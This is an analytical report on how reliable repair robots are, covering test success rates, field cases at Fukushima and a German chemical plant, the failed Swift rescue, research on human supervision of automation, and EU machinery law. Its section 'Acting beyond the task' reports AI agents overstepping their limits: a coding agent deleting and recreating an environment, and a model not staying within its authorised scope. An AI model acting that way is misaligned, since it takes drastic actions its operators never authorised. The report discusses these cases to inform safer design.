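Four tests on physical robots give counts that an operator can compare. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a robot inserted and soldered cables in electric motors. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) describes a machine that fits flat cables into connector housings. In *PACER* (2026), Liu, Tian and colleagues trained a robot arm to reach for parts on computer motherboards. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026),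 a Unitree H1-2 humanoid pulled open a laboratory door.

| Task | Successes | Rate | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting and soldering motor cables | 322 of 324 | 99.4% | Work on any other product |
| Fitting flat cables into housings | 67 of 80 | 84% | Defects that are not visible |
| Reaching motherboard parts | 87 of 100 | 87% | Removing the part |
| Opening a door | 32 of 32 | 100% | Walking up to the door and through it |

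The motor robot has the most convincing record. It processed 108 motors in a little over five hours, and the motors then passed the factory's normal checks, including a one-minute, 2.5-kilogram pull on the cables. In its two failures, the software registered a cable as fully inserted too early, and the cable came loose during later handling. If such a cable stayed in place until the motor was in use, it would be a latent fault. The robot took about 13% longer per motor than experienced workers, not counting safety pauses.

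The connector results show how failures add up over a job. When the engineers tested the two phases separately, the machine prepared the cable correctly in 43 of 50 trials and inserted a correctly aligned cable in 49 of 50. Multiplying the two rates gives 84%, which matches the success rate for the whole process. If each of the seven steps in repairing a leaking valve succeeded 98% of the time, and failures were independent, about 13% of repairs would still fail.

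Liu and colleagues ended each trial before the robot removed the part. A trial succeeded if the arm, without human intervention, reached a position from which the tester thought a fixed program could reliably take over. The 87% success rate is therefore probably an upper limit on how often the robot would have removed the part. The robot succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials with the processor fan, its best result, and 13 out of 20 with a block of connectors, its worst.

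The arm needed a lot of human help to achieve even this. After training on 710 demonstrations, it succeeded in only 12 of 100 trials. Liu and colleagues then had it make 350 practice attempts. A person labelled each result and, after most failures, took control to show the arm how to recover from where it had ended up.

The humanoid opened the same door 32 times in about five minutes, starting in front of it each time. An operator was present, but no one controlled the robot between repetitions. The engineers ended the test there rather than running it until the robot failed. The test is good evidence that the robot can repeat a movement, but not that it could handle a stiff hinge.

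A single measurement can determine whether a test catches a bad repair. In *HexaShell* (2026), AI models write code to control robots. In one task, apparently simulated, the robot had to screw nuts onto fixed bolts and succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts. It often left nuts resting on the tips of the bolts, and nearly a third of its turns went the wrong way. After the model received written advice to push down while turning clockwise, the robot succeeded in all 30. The test counted a nut only if it was properly seated, whereas a camera check for a nut on each bolt might have passed some that were not.

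Damage also needs to be measured separately, because a gripper that is out of line with a valve strains it while turning it. Kumar, Turlapati and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Valve Turning*, tested a robot arm in 18 cases, with the gripper starting up to 15 degrees out of line. The arm used the twisting forces to straighten itself, leaving a median error of less than 2.5 degrees. They report how far the arm was out of line and how much force remained, but no success rate. They measured the forces with a sensor under the valve, which few working plants would have.

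A success rate alone treats harmless and harmful failures alike. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes small ground tests of an AI system that plans spacecraft movements. One of the six inspection runs ended in a collision, which is much worse than stopping too far away to get a picture.

Popular Science reports that the company PickNik tested software that directs a robotic arm to find a spacecraft hatch, open it and move cargo bags. The article does not give the number of attempts, so it shows only that the task is possible.

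### When the scene changes

Equipment that needs repair has often bent, corroded or moved, so a success rate from a familiar scene can be misleading. Liu and colleagues tested their motherboard robot in two unfamiliar set-ups, one with a mild change from the training scenes and one with a strong change. They also trained versions of it without some of the material from the practice stage, to find out what had helped:

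| Training material | Mild change | Strong change |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| No human corrections | 13 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| No extra demonstrations | 34 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| None of the robot's own attempts | 36 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

When trained on all the material, the robot did about as well under a mild change as in the main test, but its success rate fell to 58% under a strong one. Human corrections helped most, so an operator can make a robot more robust by letting it fail and showing it how to recover. This is practical for a job that comes up every week, but not for a repair nobody has seen before.

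Learned policies do far worse without any training on the task. *AstroBench* (2026) tested a general-purpose policy on capturing floating objects such as wrenches and bottles, apparently in simulation. The policy captured 2 of 200 stationary objects and 4 of 200 moving ones. It was a version of π0.5, the model Liu and colleagues also used as their starting point. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap between 1–2% and 87% suggests that most of a robot's reliability comes from practising the particular job.

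General-purpose AI models have not closed this gap. *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, an early evaluation from 2026, reports 33 trials in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, controlled real robots on 12 tasks. Only one trial was a full success. The trials were informal and did not complete the benchmark's official procedure.

Such a model may be more useful for correcting a specialized policy than for replacing it. Wang and colleagues cite a simulated test in which Astra completed 13 of 50 tasks by commanding the robot directly. It completed 24 when it could accept or correct the movements a trained policy proposed, and about 86% of the movements in that setup came from the policy.

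A short test without human interventions is weak evidence that a robot can work alone, because the number of interventions can change quickly. In *Recova* (2026), a robot learned to draw a mahjong tile. A person took over in seven of eight attempts in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. But in a later session at four workstations, the robots completed only 22 of 31 attempts, and people were in control for 11% of the time.

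A robot may also detect a problem without being able to solve it. Pagliara and colleagues cite an automatic screwdriving system that detected five types of failure without a mistake in tests on ten industrial parts. It tried again by itself only after a time-out, and called for a person after the other four types of failure. Such a system is good enough only where someone can come to help in time.

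### How often people make mistakes

Robots' reliability should be compared with that of people, who also make mistakes in maintenance. Pagliara and colleagues cite an experiment, published by Fau in 2025, in which 67.6% of participants made mistakes when tightening five bolts in sequence with a calibrated torque wrench. Their mistakes included following the wrong order, choosing the wrong bolt and forgetting to change the torque setting.

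This is the share of people who made a mistake, not the share of bolts with something wrong. There were about 14 mistakes per 100 bolts if each of these people made only one, and more if some made several. Not every mistake would cause a leak. Experienced technicians whose colleagues check their work might do much better.

A robot that fails once in 20 attempts could therefore still be good enough to replace a person. But its 95% success rate can't be compared directly with the 32% of people who made no mistakes, because the experiment counted errors of procedure that many robot tests would miss. A robot that tightened every bolt to the right torque but in the wrong order would probably pass such a test.

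A fair comparison would require people and robots to do the same repair and face the same inspection. The motor factory came close, since its robot's motors went through the usual quality checks. But *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* compares the workers' speed with the robot's, not their error rates. Workers sometimes took more than three minutes on a motor, for instance to correct their own insertion and soldering errors. The robot's two bad insertions went uncorrected until the cables came loose. People's advantage may be more in noticing mistakes than in avoiding them, as the astronauts did when they completed every planned task on Hubble despite repeated problems.

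### Fuel debris at Fukushima

Field records include things that laboratory tests leave out, such as human mistakes in setting up the robot. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan has provided several examples since a tsunami in 2011 caused meltdowns there. Around 880 tons of hazardous material remain inside, according to AFP's *Robot arm unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026), and the radiation is dangerously high.

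In August 2024 the plant's operator, TEPCO, halted its first attempt to collect a sample of melted fuel because workers had misordered the pipes that push the sampling device into the reactor. TEPCO stopped again in September, when the device's cameras failed to send pictures. The device brought out its first sample that November and another in April 2025.

The two samples together weighed about 0.9 grams, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). That is about a billionth of the material inside. TEPCO was only collecting samples for study, so the small amount doesn't mean the robot failed. But we can't tell from two samples how well a robot would remove hundreds of tons.

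The first device was simple and had a very limited range. Its successor is a remotely operated arm 22 metres long. The Japan News' *Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed* (2026) reported in March that TEPCO hoped to use the arm from that summer. TEPCO began inserting it into the No. 2 reactor on 2 October. For about six months, the arm will take pictures, collect 3D data and use high-pressure water to cut away rails and cables that could block its path.

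TEPCO had planned to use the arm to collect a third sample in 2026 but now expects to begin in 2027 and to remove only several grams. It has also postponed full-scale removal from the early 2030s to at least 2037. TEPCO and the government still aimed to finish dismantling the plant by 2051, according to The Japan News.

Workers had to set up the first device outside the reactor's containment vessel, in an area with high radiation. Neither Jiji Press nor AFP reports the dose they received, so it can't be compared with the 0.9 grams of debris retrieved. Their work has led to only two retrievals so far. Nobody could go in and collect the debris by hand, so the relevant alternatives for comparison are waiting or using a robot that needs less work from people nearby.

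### A valve, a substation and the seabed

A robot had a clearer success at a German chemical plant. Two weeks after a fire there in November 2024, people discovered a highly explosive gas in a damaged reactor. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues explain in *Lessons from the Field* (2026) that the remedy was to let in an inert gas through a valve, but that turning the valve could set off an explosion. The plant kept people about 200 metres away.

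A team practised on a similar valve in another building and found that the robot might tip over while reaching for it. So the plant's workshop made an extension for the robot's arm, with a loop of metal rope that could pull the valve lever without a precise grip. On the day, operators drove the robot to the valve in about ten minutes and opened it. A drone outside filmed a flowmeter, which confirmed not only that the lever had moved but also that gas was flowing.

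Operators controlled all of the robot's actions. The team had developed sensors and software to help them, but could not use these because there was no time to set up a suitable radio link and the equipment could not withstand the contamination. A member of the plant's crisis team helped the operators identify the right valve in the robot's camera images. The mission is strong evidence that teleoperation can work in an emergency, but it is a single case, and teams may be less likely to publish failures than successes.

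Electrical companies use far more robots, mostly for inspection. According to *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), the international power engineering body CIGRE reported in 2020 that more than 1,000 outdoor patrol robots were in full operation worldwide. Robots that physically operate equipment are less common. In a 2024 trial by Lin and colleagues, a robot hung and removed grounding rods without a human operator in 19 of 20 attempts. These rods protect workers by connecting switched-off equipment to earth, so the trial provides little evidence about repairs on live lines.

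Remotely operated vehicles have turned valves and connected equipment on the seabed for decades. But the number of vehicles or dives doesn't show how often repairs fail, and neither does CIGRE's count of patrol robots. The operator of a live power line or a subsea well would need to know how many repairs robots started, how many they finished and how many later turned out to be faulty. Success rates from laboratories or substations are a poor substitute for these figures.

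Evidence from orbit is also limited. Turyshev notes that space robots have so far shown their abilities in only small numbers of operations, and that none has repaired a disabled maintenance robot. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations* (2026) reports that existing systems also depend heavily on standard interfaces, special tools, advance planning and supervision from the ground. In 2026 NASA tried a robotic mission with far less preparation than usual.

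### The attempt to rescue Swift

NASA's Swift telescope has studied gamma-ray bursts since 2004. Increased solar activity made it lose height faster than expected, and without help it would fall back into the atmosphere by the end of 2026. In September 2025 NASA signed a $30 million contract with Katalyst Space to raise Swift's orbit. Katalyst had about a year to design, build and launch LINK, a spacecraft with three robotic arms that would grip and lift Swift, even though the telescope had no fixtures for a robot to hold.

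Smith (2026), in *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets*, and Foust (2026), in *Learning from a satellite servicing mission’s failure*, describe what happened next:

1. LINK launched on 3 July 2026.
2. About a week later, overheating burned out switches in its power electronics. This disabled one of the three reaction wheels, which a spacecraft spins to control which way it points.
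3. Katalyst changed LINK's software and the way it operated the spacecraft to prevent a repeat.
4. A thruster valve then stopped responding, which made LINK spin. Another power switch failed, and LINK lost a second wheel.
5. Engineers worked around the clock and regained control with the thrusters, but this used up so much propellant that LINK could no longer raise Swift's orbit by a useful amount.
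6. On 19 August NASA and Katalyst announced that they had given up on the rescue.

Katalyst still hoped to fly LINK close to Swift and photograph it, but LINK never completed the approach. NASA ended its involvement on 3 September, and LINK re-entered the atmosphere on 25 September.

LINK deployed its arms as expected but never attempted to grasp the telescope, so the mission provides no evidence about whether the arms could have held a satellite without fixtures. It should still count as a failure when an operator estimates mission risk, because a robot that cannot reach its target cannot do the job. Similarly, much of the predicted risk of the robotic mission to Hubble came from its late arrival rather than from problems with its arms.

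Katalyst's chief executive, Ghonhee Lee, told Foust that the wheels had not malfunctioned. Ground tests had not revealed the interaction between the flight software, control system and hardware that caused the first failure. The short schedule probably made such surprises more likely, but a slower project would have missed the deadline. A robot already attached to a space station avoids many of these risks because it doesn't need to launch, navigate or dock before each repair.

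Software that adapts to broken hardware might eventually help. Wang and colleagues describe simulations in which a learned policy adjusted to failures, including those of spacecraft thrusters, but it recovered only partly, and the recovery did not always last.

The attempt put no repair crew in danger, and Swift was already going to be lost. But the attempt cost $30 million, and to slow Swift's fall, its operators also stopped its normal scientific observations from mid-February to late August. Without the attempt, the telescope could have spent some of its last months doing science.

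### Acting beyond the task

A robot can exceed its task only if it is free to choose another action and has something within reach to act on. Most repair robots have had little such freedom and few other objects within reach. Liu and colleagues recorded practice attempts in which their robot arm reached for the wrong part, but their overall success rate counts these errors together with all other failures.

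The better-known cases involve software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, had a disruption after the company's coding agent, Kiro, made changes. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said the engineer involved had broader access permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool.

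Both accounts could be right. Kiro may have chosen a drastic solution that no engineer wanted, and its permissions may have let it go ahead. Amazon's explanation is as much a warning for repair robots as the newspaper's, because an operator could likewise give an AI planner control over every valve in a cooling system while expecting it to use only one.

OpenAI found a related problem in internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In September 2026 the company shelved the model's public release, planned for October. This suggests that greater capability does not by itself keep an AI within its task, and that testing for the problem can detect it before release.

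Neither case involved a robot, and neither shows how often a repair robot would exceed its authority. They are still relevant because an AI planner for a robot also chooses steps towards a goal and sends commands through software, so it could shut down a pump that the crew needs because that makes a leak easier to fix. The consequences may be harder to reverse than those of deleting a computing environment. However, a robot arm moves slowly, which may give a person or another program more time to stop it.

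A planner can also exceed its task because it misinterprets its instructions. Wang and colleagues describe OrbitTAMP, a system in which a language model converts written instructions into a specification for a spacecraft's movements. On 100 test commands, the model got the specification exactly right 75% of the time. Letting it revise its answers twice after automatic checks raised this to 88%, and further revisions did not help. Some of the remaining incorrect specifications were valid in form but had the wrong meaning. Software that plans movements from such a specification may follow it perfectly and still make the spacecraft do something the instructions did not ask for.

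Limiting the robot's movements can contain some of these errors. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* describes a filter for a teleoperated humanoid that restricts how its tool can move near a neighbouring switch but leaves it free to operate the selected one. The filter would work whatever caused the tool to drift towards the wrong switch. But if the person or planner had selected the wrong switch, the filter would restrict movement near the one that needed operating and leave the robot free to operate the wrong one.

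## Whether a remote supervisor catches mistakes

A person watching a robot on video might notice that it is about to operate the wrong switch, and stop the arm. Supporters of supervised autonomy treat this person as the main safeguard. Critics reply that supervisors pay less attention as robots become more reliable, because someone who rarely sees a mistake stops looking for one. Researchers call this automation complacency.

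Whether a remote supervisor catches mistakes depends partly on how they monitor the robot. *Attune* (2026), which presents a tool for studying robot operators' attention, describes two ways of monitoring robots remotely. Some operators watch camera feeds for long periods, and others turn to a robot only when they receive an alert. The first group has to notice problems themselves, while the second relies on software to detect them. Operators in either group may then have to take over a job they were not doing.

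### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument against relying on a human to watch a machine. Bainbridge, a psychologist writing about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits, argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails, which is the hardest part of the old job.

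People need practice to stay skilled at controlling a process. An operator who has spent months watching loses fine timing and, on taking over, may repeatedly overshoot the target in both directions. This makes it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from the operator's clumsy correction. Knowledge of the process also fades without practice. In manually run plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly does not have that time.

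Citing research from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the computer is used because it makes better decisions than people do, the person checking those decisions has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

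This is awkward for the bolting system that Pagliara and colleagues designed, in which a robot does the routine work and a person handles the exceptions. JET's operators got much of their experience from routine work. If a robot had tightened all the ordinary bolts, they would have had less practice before dealing with a stuck waveguide. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack.

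Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is an argument supported by some studies, and parts of it apply to repairs better than others. Its half-hour limit on effective monitoring applies to a display on which almost nothing happens, whereas a supervisor watching a robot undo a bolt has something to follow. The limit is more worrying when a fleet of robots makes the same swap thousands of times. Supervisors can lose their repair skills however eventful the video is.

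### Taking over when automation fails

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, in tasks such as monitoring a process or controlling air traffic. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work within a function or took over later functions, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and how well people performed. The correlation runs from −1 to +1, where +1 means performance always rose with automation.

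| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |

More automation therefore improved performance while it worked but worsened performance after it failed. The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected actions. In those experiments, the correlations were +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. On this evidence, it would be safer in the valve example for software to identify the leaking valve and for a person to decide what to close.

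The evidence has clear weaknesses. A rank correlation gives the direction of an effect but not its size, so −0.90 does not mean that people performed 90% worse. At least two of the six experiments did not measure takeover, so the correlation comes from very few studies. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, although the three experiments with experts did not show a different pattern.

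In *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, Li, Wickens and colleagues describe an experiment closer to repair work, in which 36 people played astronauts controlling a simulated robot arm. Software helped them choose camera views and steer the arm, and the experimenters varied how much of each task it took over. The steering software failed in some trials, and the hazard-avoidance software failed in others. More automation again improved performance and lowered workload while it was reliable, but there were "severe performance costs" when it was not. Li and colleagues therefore prefer a medium amount. Onnasch and colleagues are more sceptical of this approach, because they found no degree of automation that brought the benefits without any of the drawbacks.

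Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people perform in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory results. Their argument is a reason to distrust exact predictions for a control room where experienced staff have alarms and can ask colleagues. It does not show that those staff would perform well, so an operator who relies on them should test how they respond to failures.

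### Whether approval improves decisions

With a human in the loop, the supervisor has the more active job of accepting or refusing the step that the software proposes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to see whether humans and AI together do better than either alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

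On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with:

- Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone.
- Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

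In one set of experiments, people using an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people using the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference on average.

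This evidence doesn't come from robot supervision, but it suggests when a person's approval is worth requiring. A person is probably better than the software at judging whether a bracket looks bent, but probably worse at judging whether a torque reading is within limits. Asking a person to approve the torque reading could therefore make the decision worse.

Average accuracy is the wrong measure for some safety checks. If a supervisor needlessly refuses ten harmless steps and stops one that would open a pressurized ammonia line, ten of those eleven decisions are wrong, but the supervisor may still be well worth having on a crewed system.

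### Supervisors of exploring robots

Two recent experiments from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested people who supervised robots. In the first, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The trial then ended, and the experimenters ran the simulation forward to see how much more ground the robot covered.

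Novices stepped in earliest, often as soon as the robot stopped, while experienced people gave it time to free itself. The robot covered significantly more ground with help from the experienced and intermediate groups than it did alone, but not with help from novices. Yet the novices who rated their confidence gave themselves 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8, so a plant could not pick its supervisors by asking how confident they felt.

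The result most relevant to repairs came from the third tunnel, where the robot kept moving but went back down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this mistake, and on average the robot did better without human help. The design may exaggerate the problem, because the mistake came late and anyone who had already intervened never saw it. Still, most participants looked for visible trouble, such as a robot stuck against a wall, and a repair robot can tighten the wrong bolt without showing any.

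The second experiment used a real Spot robot outdoors. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people, mostly novices, each supervise the robot for three 10-minute sessions while also checking pictures of objects it had detected. One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, a learned policy decided when to ask for help, based on how well the robot was likely to do alone and how much a person was likely to help.

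| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

People with the learned alerts explored 19% more ground than people who had to notice problems themselves, and they found the work less demanding. Some said the alerts were most useful when they were focused on the pictures. This supports Bainbridge's advice to use software for monitoring.

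The learned policy would need a different goal before it could supervise a repair. Jiang and colleagues trained it to increase the area explored and to avoid requests that would not help. A repair robot trained this way might cross-thread a bolt and still record progress as the bolt turned. The robot should also stop when it is in trouble and nobody can help, since continuing may do more damage than waiting.

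### The crack-inspection experiment

A nuclear inspection experiment gave more encouraging results. In *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kim, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), six people were asked to find cracks through the camera of a small wheeled robot. The test area was a rectangle of red barriers with printed pictures of cracked and sound concrete on them, not a nuclear plant.

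Each participant first learned to recognize cracks from sample pictures and practised driving the robot for two minutes. They then did two three-minute trials. In one, the participant drove the robot with a joystick, watched the plain video and counted the cracks. In the other, image-recognition software drew a green box around each crack it detected and gave a confidence score, and the participant had to confirm the real cracks and note the software's errors. Kim and colleagues had trained the software on 500 images. Half the participants did the assisted trial first, and the researchers moved the pictures between trials.

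Average accuracy rose from about 60% with plain video to 90% with the boxes, and all six people improved. After each trial they also rated the work from 0 to 10:

| Rating | Plain video | With AI boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Physical demand | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Time pressure | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Effort | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Frustration | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| How well they thought they had done | 6.0 | 9.0 |

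Frustration hardly changed because the software sometimes marked cracks that were not there, and the boxes appeared after a short delay, which distracted people from driving.

Kim and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was so small. But all six people improved, and the chance of that would have been only 1 in 64 if the boxes had made no difference, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing. The size of the effect is less certain because participants reported a total at the end, where a missed crack and one counted by mistake can cancel out.

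The experiment also compares a person using AI with a person using plain video. It does not report the software's accuracy alone on the same pictures, so it cannot show whether the person caught the software's mistakes or only counted green boxes. It also does not test complacency, because three minutes is far shorter than Bainbridge's half hour. Neither condition shows how well an inspector standing at the wall would have done.

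The results apply mainly to detecting faults and checking finished repairs, where someone looks at a surface for visible damage. The software in this experiment analysed the picture and left the driving to the person, whereas in Onnasch and colleagues' data the larger losses came when automation began to choose actions. The repair itself is harder to supervise. An inspector who is unsure about a crack can look again, but a thread can strip while the supervisor is still deciding. A camera also cannot show how tight a bolt is or whether a seal inside a joint has folded. A supervisor who finds 90% of visible cracks might find few of these hidden faults.

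### What a supervisor needs

Some mistakes leave a supervisor less time to respond than others. Bainbridge thought people could handle a failure if the process could safely run for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If nobody could build one, and the cost of failure was unacceptable, she thought the plant should not exist. Taking over from Pagliara and colleagues' bolting robot required at least 3 seconds, and signal delay would add to that. A supervisor therefore could not stop a wrench from stripping a thread in half a second. Software has to limit the force, and the supervisor can judge whether the wrench is on the right bolt.

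The supervisor also needs information that the robot's software has not interpreted. In the motor factory, the software twice registered a cable as fully inserted when it was not, and a supervisor who saw only the software's report would have approved a bad repair. The team at the German chemical plant flew a drone to film a flowmeter, so they could confirm that gas was flowing without relying on the robot's cameras.

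Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so Bainbridge's general rule was that "automatic systems should fail obviously". For example, a pump that speeds up as a pipe leaks may keep the pressure normal until it reaches its top speed. Displaying the pump's speed as well as the pressure would reveal the leak sooner.

Stopping the robot has to be safe, or the supervisor will hesitate to do it. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilized instead, and so does a repair with a coolant line open. The repair planner can mark the points where the line is closed and the part is firmly held, and require approval there before the robot starts any step it cannot safely leave half done.

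To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or else use a simulator. Supervisors of a repair robot could do, say, every tenth routine job by teleoperation. Those jobs would take longer, but nobody would enter the hazardous area. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than set responses. She also advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get so little practice at work.

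### How many robots one person can watch

Planners of robot fleets usually assume that one person can supervise several machines. The limit depends on how often each robot needs help and for how long. In the Spot experiment, the learned policy raised 10.7 alerts in 10 minutes, and the robot took about 11 seconds to recover after each. The robot therefore needed attention about 20% of the time, compared with about 40% under the fixed rule. In theory, one person could supervise five robots with the learned policy, but only two with the fixed rule.

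Five robots would be far too many in practice, because more than one can need help at the same time. If each of five robots needs help 20% of the time, independently of the others, there is about a 59% chance that at least one other already needs help when a robot calls. With three robots the chance is 36%, and with two it is 20%. An exploring robot loses only a few seconds by waiting. A wait during a repair could do much more harm, and some calls take far longer to handle. The longest interruption that Boessenkool and colleagues timed at JET lasted 28 minutes, during which the operator could not have supervised anything else.

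These sums also leave out the time a person needs to understand a robot they have not been watching. Jiang and colleagues tested one robot per person and left larger numbers to future research. Studies of automated driving give some reason for caution. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who used automation and turned to other tasks knew less about the situation around them than manual drivers did. However, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on workload and on glances away from the road as mixed.

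For safety-critical repairs, one robot per supervisor seems the right starting point during any step that could do lasting harm. An operator could add robots if their risky steps never coincide, or if each robot can wait safely for the longest time the supervisor is likely to spend on another.

### Robots that ask for help

Most participants in the tunnel experiment wanted the robot to ask for help, rather than having to decide when to step in. Supervisors then have much less watching to do, if the robot can detect when its plan is uncertain. Language models often give wrong answers with high confidence, so a planner built on one needs more than its own confidence estimate to determine when to ask.

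*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents a method called KnowNo for robots whose planner is a language model. The planner generates several possible next steps, and a statistical technique called conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. The robot carries out the step that remains, or asks a person if there is more than one. For example, if a robot is told to close "the valve" and there are two similar valves in front of it, it should ask which one.

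Conformal prediction sets the cut-off from past cases. Suppose engineers have 99 situations for which they know the right step, and want the right step to survive the cut 90% of the time. They proceed as follows:

1. They give the right step in each situation a doubt score, which is high if the planner thought that step unlikely.
2. They sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off.
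3. In a new situation, the robot keeps every step whose doubt score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new situation comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones, the doubt score of its right step is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks among their scores. Ninety of those ranks are within the cut-off, so the right step stays on the list at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the planner is badly overconfident, though a poor planner leaves more steps on the list and asks for help more often.

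The guarantee holds only for situations like the tested ones, which damaged equipment may not resemble. It is also an average, so the robot may do much better than 90% on easy choices and much worse on hard ones. If each of the seven steps in the valve job had its own 90% guarantee and the errors were independent, the robot would keep the right step among its options all seven times in only 48% of attempts. Engineers can ask for a stricter guarantee, but an error rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 past cases with known answers. With fewer, the method cannot rule out any step, and the robot has to ask for help every time. Engineers may have that many cases for swapping computer cartridges, but not for a repair nobody has done before.

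Most importantly, the guarantee covers the choice of step, not its execution. KnowNo may correctly leave "tighten the upper bolt" as the only option, but the socket may then slip and round off the bolt's head. If the robot wrongly registers the bolt as tight, the planner moves on to a step that is right only if the bolt is tight. Wang and colleagues note that errors in detecting success can mislead planning in this way. To detect when to ask for help during a movement, a robot would need separate measurements of force and position, and those measurements would need to be tested on real hardware.

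A robot's request for help also has to reach someone who can deal with it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), a nursing robot passed each failure either to a remote operator or to one on site, who had to put aside other work to help. In a reactor vessel, on-site help would mean sending a person in as a fallback, so the remote supervisor would get nearly every request, probably without having followed the job. The robot could at least include recent video and sensor readings with its request to give the supervisor some context.

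Sometimes the remote supervisor won't answer in time. Wang and colleagues want designers to specify beforehand who may approve or cancel an action, and what the robot may do by itself if no answer comes by the deadline. If a valve is leaking, for example, the robot might be allowed to close the line and hold the part still, but not to start removing anything.

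## What law requires and who is responsible

Whether a robot may legally continue a repair when no supervisor answers depends on where it works. A company that sells a repair robot in the European Union must comply with the EU's machinery law and, in some cases, its AI Act. NASA has its own rules for crewed spacecraft, and national regulators set the rules for nuclear operators. These rules mostly cover what a person must be able to see, stop or take over, and none of them contains a general ban on repairs that no person approves.

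### Machinery law in the EU

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It sets requirements for how manufacturers design machines, and member states may add rules to protect the people who install and use them.

The regulation has a category, "autonomous mobile machinery", for robots that move around as they work. These machines have a mode in which they ensure their own essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". Where relevant, they must have a supervisory function that lets a person elsewhere receive information and alerts and give limited orders. That person does not have to watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active.

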